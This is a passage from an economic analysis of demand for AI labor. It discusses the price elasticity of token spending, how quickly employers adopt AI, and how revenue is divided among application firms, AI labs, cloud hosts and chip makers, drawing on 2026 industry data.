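The insurer's spending on AI jumps when the price drops below $30, because AI replaces its staff. After that, AI already does all 1,000 reviews, so each further price cut lowers what the insurer pays for them. Spending falls at $12.50 because the insurer wants only 400 second reviews, too few to offset the lower price. It rises at $6.25 because reviewing small claims becomes worthwhile, then falls again once the insurer reviews nearly all its claims. Elasticity therefore varies with the price, and an estimate made before AI takes over a kind of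 work may be far too high afterwards. Spending would change more smoothly across a whole economy, since AI would replace staff at different prices in different jobs.

It is unclear how much of today's AI spending replaces wages. Stevens (2026) wrote in *Payrolls to Prompts* in January that there was little evidence on whether firms were substituting AI for labor.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, has no natural limit, because extra compute can always allow a longer or more careful attempt. This is plausible for drug discovery or mathematics, but much less so for sorting email, where more thinking soon stops improving the answer.

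### When tokens are a small part of the cost

A buyer of AI labor also pays for supervision, integration and mistakes. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which discusses using AI to evaluate work, predicts a Jevons effect only if costs like these do not dominate. In that case, a company might respond to lower prices by judging a proposal on twenty criteria instead of three. If a person has to review each judgement, cheaper tokens will make little difference.

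Suppose tokens make up a fraction k of the cost of a finished piece of work, and each piece always needs the same number of tokens. A 1 percent fall in the token price then lowers the cost of the work by only k percent. If the elasticity of demand for finished work is n, the elasticity of demand for tokens is k × n, so a lower token price raises spending on tokens only if n is greater than 1/k.

For the light user of Fable 5.2 described earlier, k is about 7 percent, so cheaper tokens would increase spending on tokens only if demand for the finished work had an elasticity above 14. For the heavy user, k is 84 percent, so an elasticity of about 1.2 would be enough. But if token prices fell tenfold and this user bought no more tokens, k would drop to 35 percent, and the required elasticity would rise to 2.9. Price cuts can therefore weaken the effect of later ones. If good supervisors also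 became scarce and more expensive, k would fall further.

When tokens get cheaper, buyers can use more of them on each task, for example by having a second agent check the first. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) therefore divides the response to a price cut into a scale effect, as firms do more tasks, and an intensity effect, as they adopt agent designs that use more compute per task. If the intensity effect is strong enough, spending on tokens can grow even when they start as a small part of the cost.

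Liability is harder to reduce in this way. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds the expected cost of a harmful mistake to the cost of compute. It argues that when an AI signs a contract or settles a payment, this cost is orders of magnitude larger than that of the compute and does not fall when tokens get cheaper. Extra checking might still reduce it by making mistakes rarer.

*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) predicts that overall price elasticity will fall as AI becomes part of business software, robots and medical equipment, because buyers who use it for these purposes cannot easily do without it. The paper describes developers who are only experimenting as much more responsive to price, but it gives no measurements to support this comparison.

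### Measured responses to price

The most careful estimate comes from Demirer and colleagues, who used 32,539 daily observations of companies selling open-weight models on OpenRouter. Comparing all models on the same date gave an elasticity of 0.55, but this understates the effect of price because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. Adjusting for lasting differences between models raised the estimate to 1.08. The researchers' preferred method, which gave the estimate of about 1.1 mentioned earlier, compares companies selling the same model on the same day and also adjusts for lasting differences between those companies.

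The standard error of that estimate is 0.22, so the data are compatible with an elasticity between about 0.7 and 1.5. Halving the price would reduce spending by a fifth at the low end of this range and increase it by two-fifths at the high end. The estimate also includes customers who moved from one seller to another, so elasticity for the whole market must be lower. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. They say the response could be larger over several years, because firms need time to decide how to use AI.

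Other analyses of OpenRouter data are less informative. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, found that models priced 10 percent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more. That implies an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07, but the comparison does not adjust for quality. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by whoisnnamdi, estimated an elasticity of almost exactly 1 and found that price explained only 18 percent of the variation in a given model's token volume.

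A large price cut in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. GPT-5.6 had three versions: Luna (the cheapest), Terra (the middle) and Sol (the top). On July 27, OpenRouter began selling Luna and Terra at half price. Three days later, OpenAI cut its own prices by about 80 percent for Luna, to $1.20 per million output tokens, and by 20 percent for Terra, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* puts the combined discounts at 90 percent for Luna and 60 percent for Terra. Sol's price did not change, so it can serve as a control. The table uses the token growth that OpenRouter (2026) reported, and its last column gives the elasticity after removing Sol's growth.

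| Model | Price cut | Growth in daily tokens | Change in spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8x | 1.4x | 1.1 |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6x | 2.2x | 1.8 |
| Sol | none | 1.1x | 1.1x | |

Customers spent more on both discounted models. But they could have moved work from Google's or Anthropic's models, or run jobs early during a temporary sale, so these figures are weak evidence about spending across the whole market. OpenRouter's customers also switch to cheaper models far faster than other groups do, according to the data company YipitData.

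The price customers paid doubled on August 14, when OpenRouter's discount ended, although OpenAI's own cuts remained. Over the next six days, customers used an average of 38 percent more tokens a day on Luna and Terra combined than during the sale. A few very large customers accounted for most of the increase. Perhaps they tested the models during the sale and then began using them for regular work, which would mean that a brief price cut can have a lasting effect, but six days is too short to tell.

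### Why rising use does not measure elasticity

Figures for the whole industry seem to show a much stronger response. Fortune (2026) reports that analysts at the consulting firm Bain found token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token use grew 450 percent. Spending would then have grown 2.75-fold, which implies an elasticity of about 2.5 if the price cut caused all the growth in use. However, the analysts attributed much of that growth to companies upgrading to better models and giving agents more complex tasks.

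*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) separates the effects of price and quality by assuming that customers will pay a price p = ωf(q) − δt, where q is the model's quality, t is the number of tokens sold, and ω and δ are constants. Suppose the quality term, ωf(q), is $10 per million tokens, and the price customers will pay falls by $1 for each extra trillion tokens sold. At a price of $6, they buy 4 trillion tokens. A better model then raises the quality term to $16, and the lab cuts the price to $4. Customers now buy 12 trillion tokens. Use has tripled after a price cut of a third, which looks like an elasticity of 2.7. But if the lab had cut the price of the old model to $4, customers would have bought 6 trillion tokens and spent the same amount as before, so the true elasticity between those two prices is 1.

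In OpenRouter's 2025 data, the average price per token hardly changed, so a lower price cannot explain the rapid growth in use. Over the same period, the ability score of the model behind the median token rose steadily from 0.30 to 0.44 on the index that Demirer and colleagues used. One could instead say that the price of a given level of ability fell, but the measured elasticity would then depend heavily on how one scores ability.

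Average prices can also fall because customers choose cheaper models. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites figures from the cloud company Vercel, where OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled from June to July 2026. The value of those tokens at published prices rose only about 15 percent. OpenAI did not cut prices until July 30, so the difference must come mainly from a change in what customers bought.

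Extra use by subscribers may bring in no extra revenue. Peterson also reports that companies already subscribing to ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 were generating about four times as many output tokens by March 2026.

The average price that American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41 percent between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to 68 cents, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). In August, the top 1 percent of firms by AI spending cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent. An elasticity below 1 could explain this cut, but so could managers steering employees toward cheaper models, which Ramp's chief economist said was happening.

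### One lab's price cut and a market-wide fall

A single lab faces a much higher elasticity than the whole market does, because it can take customers from its rivals. Suppose two labs each sell 50 million hours of AI work at $10 an hour. One cuts its price to $9, wins 13 million hours from the other and sells 4 million more to new buyers. Its revenue rises from $500 million to $603 million, which implies an elasticity of about 2.8. If the other lab then matches the cut, and the market's elasticity is 0.7, each lab sells about 54 million hours and earns only $484 million.

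The leader's gain lasts only while its rival's price stays higher. If competition or cheaper computing lowers everyone's prices equally and market elasticity is above 1, all the labs' revenues rise together and the leader grows no faster than its rivals. Jevons argued similarly that Britain could not keep an advantage through fuel-saving inventions that its competitors could also use.

However, some customers don't switch even when a competitor charges much less. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80 percent of tokens on OpenRouter even though they cost six times as much as open-weight models on average. Among the closed labs, OpenAI was gaining token share through lower prices by September 2026. Its average price on Ramp had fallen to 48 cents per million tokens, compared with Anthropic's 90 cents, so it needed to sell almost twice as many tokens to earn the same revenue.

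After Luna's 90 percent price cut, customers on OpenRouter spent 1.4 times as much, but OpenAI had to serve nearly 14 times as many tokens, which takes more compute. OpenAI said that one set of software improvements had reduced the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20 percent, a small saving compared with that increase. A small model like Luna may still be cheap enough to run that the price cut pays off, but a lab that is short of chips might have a better use for the compute.

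A leader whose AI workers had no close substitute would face roughly the same elasticity of demand as the whole market. If that elasticity were below 1, the leader would earn more by raising its price and selling less work, which would also free chips for training its next model.

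## How fast do employers adopt AI workers?

An employer can open an account with an AI lab in minutes, but it usually has to reorganize its work before AI can take over much of a job. Suppose an insurer wants AI agents to review its claims. Managers first have to divide the work between agents and staff, because reviewers also phone repair shops and calm angry customers. Engineers have to connect the agents to policies, payment records and old letters, which may be stored in several systems, and limit what the agents can change. Someone has to decide which reviews a person will check. Lawyers have to settle who bears the loss when an agent wrongly refuses a claim, since the customer will sue the insurer, not the lab. The insurer saves no wages until it retrains, moves or dismisses the reviewers it no longer needs.

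Until most of this is done, the insurer needs only enough tokens for trials. The lab may have the best model for a year or more before this customer's bill becomes large.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

After Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, American factories took about 40 years to get half of their mechanical power from electric motors. In 1899, the share was still less than 5 percent, as the economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990.

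Electric motors were slow to raise productivity, mainly because factories had to be rearranged to make full use of them. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through overhead shafts and belts. Many owners replaced the engine with one large motor, which saved little. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because a factory could then arrange its machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building, and few owners would scrap a sound factory to get one. Productivity in American manufacturing rose sharply only in the 1920s.

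The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a related pattern, the productivity J-curve, in a paper first circulated in 2018. A firm that adopts a major technology invests time and money in new processes and training, which official statistics mostly do not count as output. Suppose ten of a firm's 100 workers spend a year redesigning its work. Measured output per worker falls by 10 percent that year and rises later if the redesign succeeds. The economists estimated that counting such investment related to computers and software would put US productivity 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017.

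Disappointing early results from AI are not evidence of a J-curve, because a technology that never pays off also begins with high costs and few benefits. But they give a cautious finance director a reason to hold down the AI budget for now.

### Firms that have tried AI

The broadest American measure of adoption is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, out of a sample of 1.2 million, as Willison explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The survey asks whether a business used AI in any of its functions during the past two weeks. The share of employers that said yes rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

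Older figures are not comparable, because until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. In October 2026, an executive order led the bureau to change the wording again and ask about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. The new name does not seem to have confused many respondents, since the share was 25.0 percent in the survey ending November 1.

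A firm with three employees counts as much in these percentages as one with 30,000. In Willison's averages, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent of firms with fewer than 50. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the start of 2026 and that those firms employed 32 percent of workers.

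Firms have become better at predicting their own adoption. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent within six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to TechInformed's report on a government working paper. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between December and May, 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months. Actual use that autumn was slightly higher.

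Payment records give a higher figure. Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for more than 85,000 American businesses, counts a firm as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8 percent did in October 2026. The September figures ranged from 80 percent in the information sector to 33 percent in hotels and restaurants. Ramp's customers are not a representative sample of American firms, and its records miss free tools and employees' personal accounts.

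Surveys of managers give higher figures still. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organization regularly used AI somewhere (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). More than a third of the respondents worked for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

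These percentages don't track revenue closely. The Census share rose by about two-fifths in the 11 months to October 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate more than quadrupled in the first ten months of the year. Most of the new revenue must therefore have come from firms that already used AI and spent more on it.

### Firms that spend heavily

Among Ramp's customers, heavy buyers of AI spend far more than ordinary ones. The table gives Kharazian's October medians for each group of firms that pay for AI.

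| Firms paying for AI | Spending per employee per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $16.32 | $196 |
| Top 10 percent | $801 | $9,600 |
| Top 1 percent | $10,200 | $122,000 |

The median firm spends less on AI per employee than one $20 subscription. The top 1 percent spend as much on AI as many firms pay in salaries. Part of that spending probably doesn't go to AI workers, because a software company that builds its product on Claude pays for every token its customers use.

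Even if every remaining firm in Ramp's data began paying for AI, the number of buyers would grow by only about three-quarters. If the median firm came to spend like one in the top 10 percent, its AI bill would grow 49-fold. The labs' future revenue therefore depends far more on whether typical firms raise their spending to that level than on whether more firms start paying. This mostly has not happened so far, and Kharazian describes growth at the median firm and in the top 10 percent as sluggish.

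Kharazian also estimates that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from this group. If the other 99 percent doubled their spending, a 25 percent cut by the top 1 percent would cancel the gain. Most of these top spenders are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital, so a drop in venture funding could hurt many of them at once.

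Figures for so few firms can change as late transactions arrive. For example, the nearly 10 percent cut in spending by the top 1 percent of firms in August may not have happened. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put their spending per employee at $7,205 that month, but Ramp later raised the figure to $8,568.

Ramp's data are also a poor guide to the labs' total growth. Kharazian found that the businesses in the data spent only 0.5 percent more on Anthropic's tokens in October than in September, while Anthropic's run rate grew 14 percent. The data probably include little of what the largest companies buy, or of sales through cloud marketplaces.

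Anthropic's accounts show a similar concentration on a larger scale. About 250 customers each paid more than $10 million in the year to September 2026, so together they paid at least $2.5 billion. About 10,000 others paid between $100,000 and $1 million each, which may have totaled as little as $1 billion.

Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent at the end of September, while many software companies would be pleased with 120 percent. This measure is a group of customers' current spending divided by the same customers' spending a year earlier. Customers who left count as spending nothing, and new customers are excluded.

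The measure is an average weighted by money, so a few customers can dominate it. Suppose ten customers each paid $100,000 last year. Two have since left, seven now pay $200,000 each, and one pays $7.6 million. Together they pay $9 million, nine times as much as before, although nine of the ten have either left or only doubled their spending. A similar skew is quite possible at Anthropic, whose five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue.

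If the 900 percent covers all of Anthropic's customers over the same period as the twelvefold rise in its third-quarter revenue, the customers it already had in 2025 brought in nearly three-quarters of that quarter's revenue. But some of them sell AI products of their own, so their increased spending may reflect decisions by thousands of smaller firms to start using AI.

### Are employers replacing people?

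Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of weekly token use by Ramp's customers fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of their card payments. An even spread over the week would give Sunday 14.3 percent. AI use should hold up at weekends if companies leave agents to work unsupervised, so Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most of it during working hours. The pattern does not rule out agents that work alone for hours on weekdays, or that answer customers who mostly write on those days.

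Few firms report that AI has affected their staffing. In a Census supplement covering the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 percent of firms said AI had increased their total employment in the past six months, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. For the next three, they predicted 1.4 percent higher productivity and 0.7 percent fewer jobs, which would do little to finance a takeoff.

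*Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms in which employment grew 10 percent at those that adopted AI. But growing firms buy more of most things, so AI may not have caused the hiring. Ramp also has a commercial interest in AI adoption because it sells software for managing AI spending.

Young workers may be an exception. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites a Stanford study of American payrolls, which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI had lagged behind that of their peers in other jobs, mainly because hiring was weaker. Cautious employers would probably begin this way, since leaving a vacancy open is easier than dismissing someone.

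### Call centers as a test

Call centers should be among the first employers to buy AI labor in large quantities. Their work is done in speech or text, much of it is repetitive, and companies already measure its cost per call.

Call center employment has begun to fall. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the number of workers worldwide 5.3 percent below its peak in December 2023. The firm has recorded year-over-year declines in each of the latest eight quarters and in no earlier quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call center employment used to grow in step with other office work, but since the launch of ChatGPT it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing. That difference is better evidence of AI's influence than the worldwide decline, although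 self-service apps or a correction after pandemic hiring could also have contributed.

Yet the Philippines, one of the largest suppliers of call center work, is still hiring. The Straits Times reports that its contact center and business process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a 3.7 percent increase, bringing the total to 1.68 million. Both sets of figures can be right, because a company may close an American call center, give the simple questions to a chatbot and send the rest to Manila. AI also makes foreign workers easier to employ. An economist told Fortune (2026) that labor trades more easily between countries "when language can be traded more seamlessly". The Philippine total also includes office work other than calls, and it stops at the end of 2025, before the steepest fall in Revelio Labs' data. The industry has since cut its best-case employment target for 2028, which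 covers a slightly broader group of companies, from 2.5 million to 2.14 million.

AI has so far helped call center staff at least as much as it has replaced them. In a 2025 study cited by The Straits Times, support workers with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour, so a company could handle the same number of problems with 13 percent fewer people. Replacing people outright has proved harder. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents, but in 2025 it began hiring people again because service quality had suffered.

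Revelio Labs found that only 10.8 percent of workers who left call centers in middle-income countries for other jobs moved into better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

The speed of the decline matters most to the labs. A fall of 5.3 percent in about two and a half years is roughly 2 percent a year, in an occupation that looked unusually easy to automate. AI spending may be starting to change faster than employment. In October, customer service and support departments accounted for 13.3 percent of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department, up from 0.8 percent in June.

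### Will AI workers fit in more easily than software did?

The best-known argument for slow adoption is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people, organizations and laws change slowly even when models improve quickly. One of their examples is a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Hospitals learn from such experiences to test a new system on their own patients before they trust it, and they have to wait just as long for the patients' outcomes when the model is more capable.

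Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that some attempts to automate all human labor look unpromising on technical and economic grounds, and that AI can do more good by working with people. If employers agree, they will treat AI as a tool for their staff, and the labs will compete for what employers spend on top of wages instead of the wages themselves.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that adoption could be fast. He imagined a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company as a new employee does, reads its documents, uses its existing software and takes instructions in plain language. It would adapt to the company, so the company would not have to adapt to it as it does to ordinary software. He thought such workers might arrive before firms had finished fitting weaker models into their processes,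 in which case revenue could jump.

Coding agents come closest to the drop-in worker, and firms adopted them very quickly. Engineering teams still account for 72 percent of the spending in Kharazian's department data. But programming suits agents unusually well. The material is already digital, and automatic tests catch many mistakes, whereas lawyers have no test that proves a contract sound. Programmers can also undo most of the mistakes that tests miss.

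A drop-in AI worker would avoid much of the work of connecting systems, and coding agents can already do some of what remains. Employers would still have to decide how far to trust it and who is liable for its mistakes. Sensible employers don't let a new recruit approve large payments in the first week, and an AI worker's mistakes may be harder to foresee than a person's. But after a company has tested one agent in a job, it can run a thousand copies without repeating most of the tests, which it can't do with human recruits. Adoption might therefore be slow until a company approves an agent and very fast afterwards.

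### How delay limits revenue

Revenue can grow because models improve or because more people use existing models. You and Bye call the second process diffusion and expect it to slow after a few years, whereas better models can keep creating new demand. They argue that revenue would still grow for a while if progress stopped. They suggest that if OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passed $300 billion a year by August 2027 and progress then stopped, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. They cannot tell whether each new level of ability starts its own diffusion curve.

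Diffusion usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the last buyers join. Let M be the labs' yearly revenue once everyone who will adopt has done so, and s the share of M that they earn at present. The simplest S-curve, the logistic, is

s/(1 − s) = s₀/(1 − s₀) × e^(kt)

Here s₀ is the share at the start, t is the number of years since then and k sets the speed. If revenue takes T years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of M, k is about 4.4/T.

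Suppose existing models could eventually earn $5 trillion a year, and the labs now earn $100 billion, or 2 percent of that.

| Years from 10% to 90% | Revenue after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $234 billion | $1.1 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| 10 | $153 billion | $354 billion | $776 billion |
| 20 | $124 billion | $190 billion | $288 billion |

If adoption took ten years, the labs would earn $354 billion in the third year, 7 percent of the eventual market. Doubling that market to $10 trillion, with the same starting revenue of $100 billion, would raise third-year revenue to $364 billion. That adds only 3 percent to the money available for chips during a three-year takeoff, while halving the adoption time would triple that money.

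If adoption takes ten years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, revenue also never grows by more than 55 percent a year. The two leading labs' revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025. Adoption alone could explain that only if it rose from 10 to 90 percent in less than three years, which seems unlikely given the surveys. Better models must have enlarged the market while firms were still adopting the old ones, much as You and Bye suggest happened with coding agents.

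Slow adoption helps a leader's rivals. Suppose the leader releases a model that opens the $5 trillion market, and a rival matches it seven months later, the average time Chinese developers have taken to catch up with American ones. On the ten-year curve, the labs' revenue would by then have risen from 2 percent to 2.6 percent of the eventual total. Nearly all buyers would still be uncommitted and could choose either supplier. The head start is worth much more if the leader's first customers stay and multiply their spending, as Anthropic's did, or if the leader has a better model ready when the rival catches up.

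## Who keeps the money paid for AI labor?

Suppose an insurer pays a software company $1 for an AI agent's work reviewing claims. The software company, or application firm, pays a lab for the model behind the agent. The lab pays a cloud host for computing power, and the host buys chips from a designer such as Nvidia. Nvidia pays TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture its chips and buys memory from companies such as South Korea's SK Hynix.

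Application firms keep very different shares of their revenue. In 2025 the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners reported that the fastest-growing AI startups it studied had gross margins of about 25 percent, and steadier ones about 60 percent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the product, which here are mainly models and hosting. If an employer buys an agent such as Claude Code directly from the lab that makes it, no application firm takes a share.

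### What the lab keeps

Anthropic's accounts show how much of a lab's revenue goes to compute. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes a measure the company calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by spending on compute and infrastructure. The table combines Tully's figures with those of Sacra, Nolan and Parekh (2026). The results for the first quarter of 2026 are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures.

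| Quarter | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.40 | | |
| Q4 2025 | about $0.70 | | |
| Q1 2026 | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion | about −12% |
| Q2 2026 | $2.08 | +$974 million | 19% |
| Q3 2026 | $1.72 | −$567 million | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out stock-based pay and charitable donations, including $2 billion in the third quarter to match employees' gifts. Revenue per dollar of compute fell that quarter mainly because Anthropic bought expensive short-term compute.

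Anthropic's compute figure includes the chips it uses for training and research, which a gross margin leaves out, and omits direct costs other than compute, such as customer support. Its $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute therefore does not translate into a gross margin of 52 percent. If Anthropic had doubled its research in the second quarter and sold the same work, the ratio would have fallen but its gross margin would not have changed.

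Anthropic's gross margin may be much higher. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 15 percent of revenue, which implies a gross margin of 85 percent. Before Anthropic published its accounts, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) had estimated a margin of only about 44 percent for the second quarter. Part of the gap may come from different ways of dividing the cost of shared chips between customers and researchers.

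Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of computing costs for research, but Anthropic's entire compute bill for the half-year was $8.9 billion, so his figure probably includes researchers' pay. Subtracting the cost of serving customers from the entire bill leaves about $6.5 billion for research and training compute, or about 40 cents of every dollar of revenue.

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute of all kinds and had 15 cents left as adjusted profit. The other 27 cents went to salaries, cloud companies' sales fees and other expenses.

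### What the cloud host keeps

Cloud companies earn money from AI labs by renting them computers and by taking a fee when customers buy the labs' models through cloud marketplaces. Sales through these marketplaces rose from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48 percent in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

Anthropic does not publish the fees as a percentage of each sale. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026), which draws on The Information, reports that Amazon has received about half of the gross profit on sales made through it. If serving a customer costs 15 cents per dollar of sales, the gross profit is 85 cents and Amazon's half is about 42 cents. If all the marketplaces charge the same, their fees are 20 percent of Anthropic's total revenue, or about 11 percent using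 PitchBook's lower gross margin. PYMNTS also describes forecasts from early 2026 that put the fees at roughly a tenth of revenue.

OpenAI has to pay Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue through 2030, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. Malik (2026) reported that the companies revised their partnership in July 2026, when Microsoft gave up exclusive access to OpenAI's models. They may have changed the revenue share too.

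Microsoft earns far more than that from OpenAI, presumably because OpenAI also rents its computers. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) puts Microsoft's income from its agreements with OpenAI at about $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. OpenAI's own revenue that quarter was also $10 billion, so it owed Microsoft about as much as it took in and had to pay its staff and other suppliers with investors' money. Microsoft may also have to wait for its share, as OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of June, according to Prior (2026).

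Hosts still collect payments from a lab when its sales fall. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) found that Anthropic owes Microsoft, Google and Amazon minimum payments under its agreements with them, "regardless of actual usage". Most of Anthropic's customers, however, can cut their spending at short notice. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had been 20 percent lower with the same compute bill, compute would have taken 73 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 58.

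### What the chip companies keep

The suppliers' margins in this table are a year older than the labs' figures. Compute became scarcer in the meantime, so most of the suppliers' margins have probably not fallen.

| Company | Quarter | Revenue | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | August–October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 63% |
| TSMC | July–September 2025 | $33.1 billion | 51% |
| SK Hynix | July–September 2025 | about $17 billion | 47% |
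| Amazon's cloud business | July–September 2025 | $33.0 billion | 35% |
| Google Cloud | July–September 2025 | $15.2 billion | 24% |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −3% |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $10 billion | −109% |

Cloud companies may earn less from renting out AI chips than from their other services. The Information reported in October 2025 that Oracle's gross margin on renting out servers with Nvidia chips was only about 14 percent.

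We can roughly estimate where the insurer's dollar goes. We assume that the application firm spends 60 cents on the model and that the lab divides its revenue as Anthropic did in the third quarter, with marketplace fees at 15 percent of revenue. We also assume that the host keeps all of the fees and a quarter of the rent it charges as profit. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80 percent of a data center's cost, so we use the same share for the host's costs. We assume that 70 percent of this equipment money goes to the chip designer, and we use the margins in the table for the chip companies.

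| Cents from the insurer's dollar | Receives | Pays to the next company | Other costs | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application firm | 100 | 60 | | 40, before staff and sales costs |
| Lab | 60 | 44 | 7 | 9 |
| Cloud host | 44 | 15 | 11 | 18 |
| Chip designer | 15 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Chip and memory makers | 4 | | 2 | 2 |

Every row is an estimate, and the host's is the least certain. If the host earned only 14 percent on the rent, it would keep 14 cents instead of 18. The host can also be the chip designer. Anthropic's two largest compute deals involve Google's and Amazon's own chips, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Those companies may therefore keep some of the profit that would otherwise go to Nvidia. The lab's 9 cents exclude the costs of share-based pay and donations. Including those costs, Anthropic made a small loss.

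### What decides the split

The economist David Teece asked in his 1986 paper "Profiting from Technological Innovation" why inventors often earn less from an invention than other companies do. He argued that inventors do well if their product is hard to copy, but that otherwise the profit tends to go to whoever owns the "complementary assets" needed to sell it, such as factories, distribution and service. One of his examples was the British company EMI, which introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Hospitals needed training and support that EMI was poorly equipped to provide. Competitors such as General Electric took over the market, and EMI left the business within about eight years.

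AI labs are in some ways in EMI's position. Rivals can match a new model within months, and the labs own few of the data centers they need. But Teece thought complementary assets, such as data centers, were a serious problem only when they were specialized or hard to obtain. An inventor that can choose among many ordinary factories does not have to share much profit with any of them.

Suppose a chip costs its owner $1 an hour to provide, and the leading lab can earn $10 an hour from it and the next-best lab $8. If chips are plentiful and have many owners, the rent falls to about $1 and the leading lab keeps about $9. If there is only one chip, its owner can charge at least $8, because the other lab would pay that much, and the leading lab keeps at most $2. During a shortage, a lab keeps at most the difference between what it can earn from the chips and what the next-best user could.

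Substitutes limit what any one supplier can charge. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so it can threaten to move work from one to another. TSMC manufactures most of these chips and has no equal competitor. Yet its margin is lower than Nvidia's, perhaps because it depends on long relationships with a few very large customers.

The company that deals directly with the customer can also replace its suppliers without the customer noticing. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 coding model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and kept its users. Sacra also reports that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. A lab that sells its own applications gets closer to the final customer, but it may lose some of the application firms that buy its models.

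Cloud marketplaces give their owners some of the same power. Google sells Claude on the same platform as Gemini, its own competing model.

### Do labs or their suppliers capture the value?

Anthropic and OpenAI take in 89 percent of the nearly $80 billion in annual revenue of a group of 34 leading AI startups, according to The Decoder. This share is the strongest evidence that the labs capture most of the value in AI software. The Decoder reports that investors such as Sequoia see it as proof that model makers matter more than application firms.

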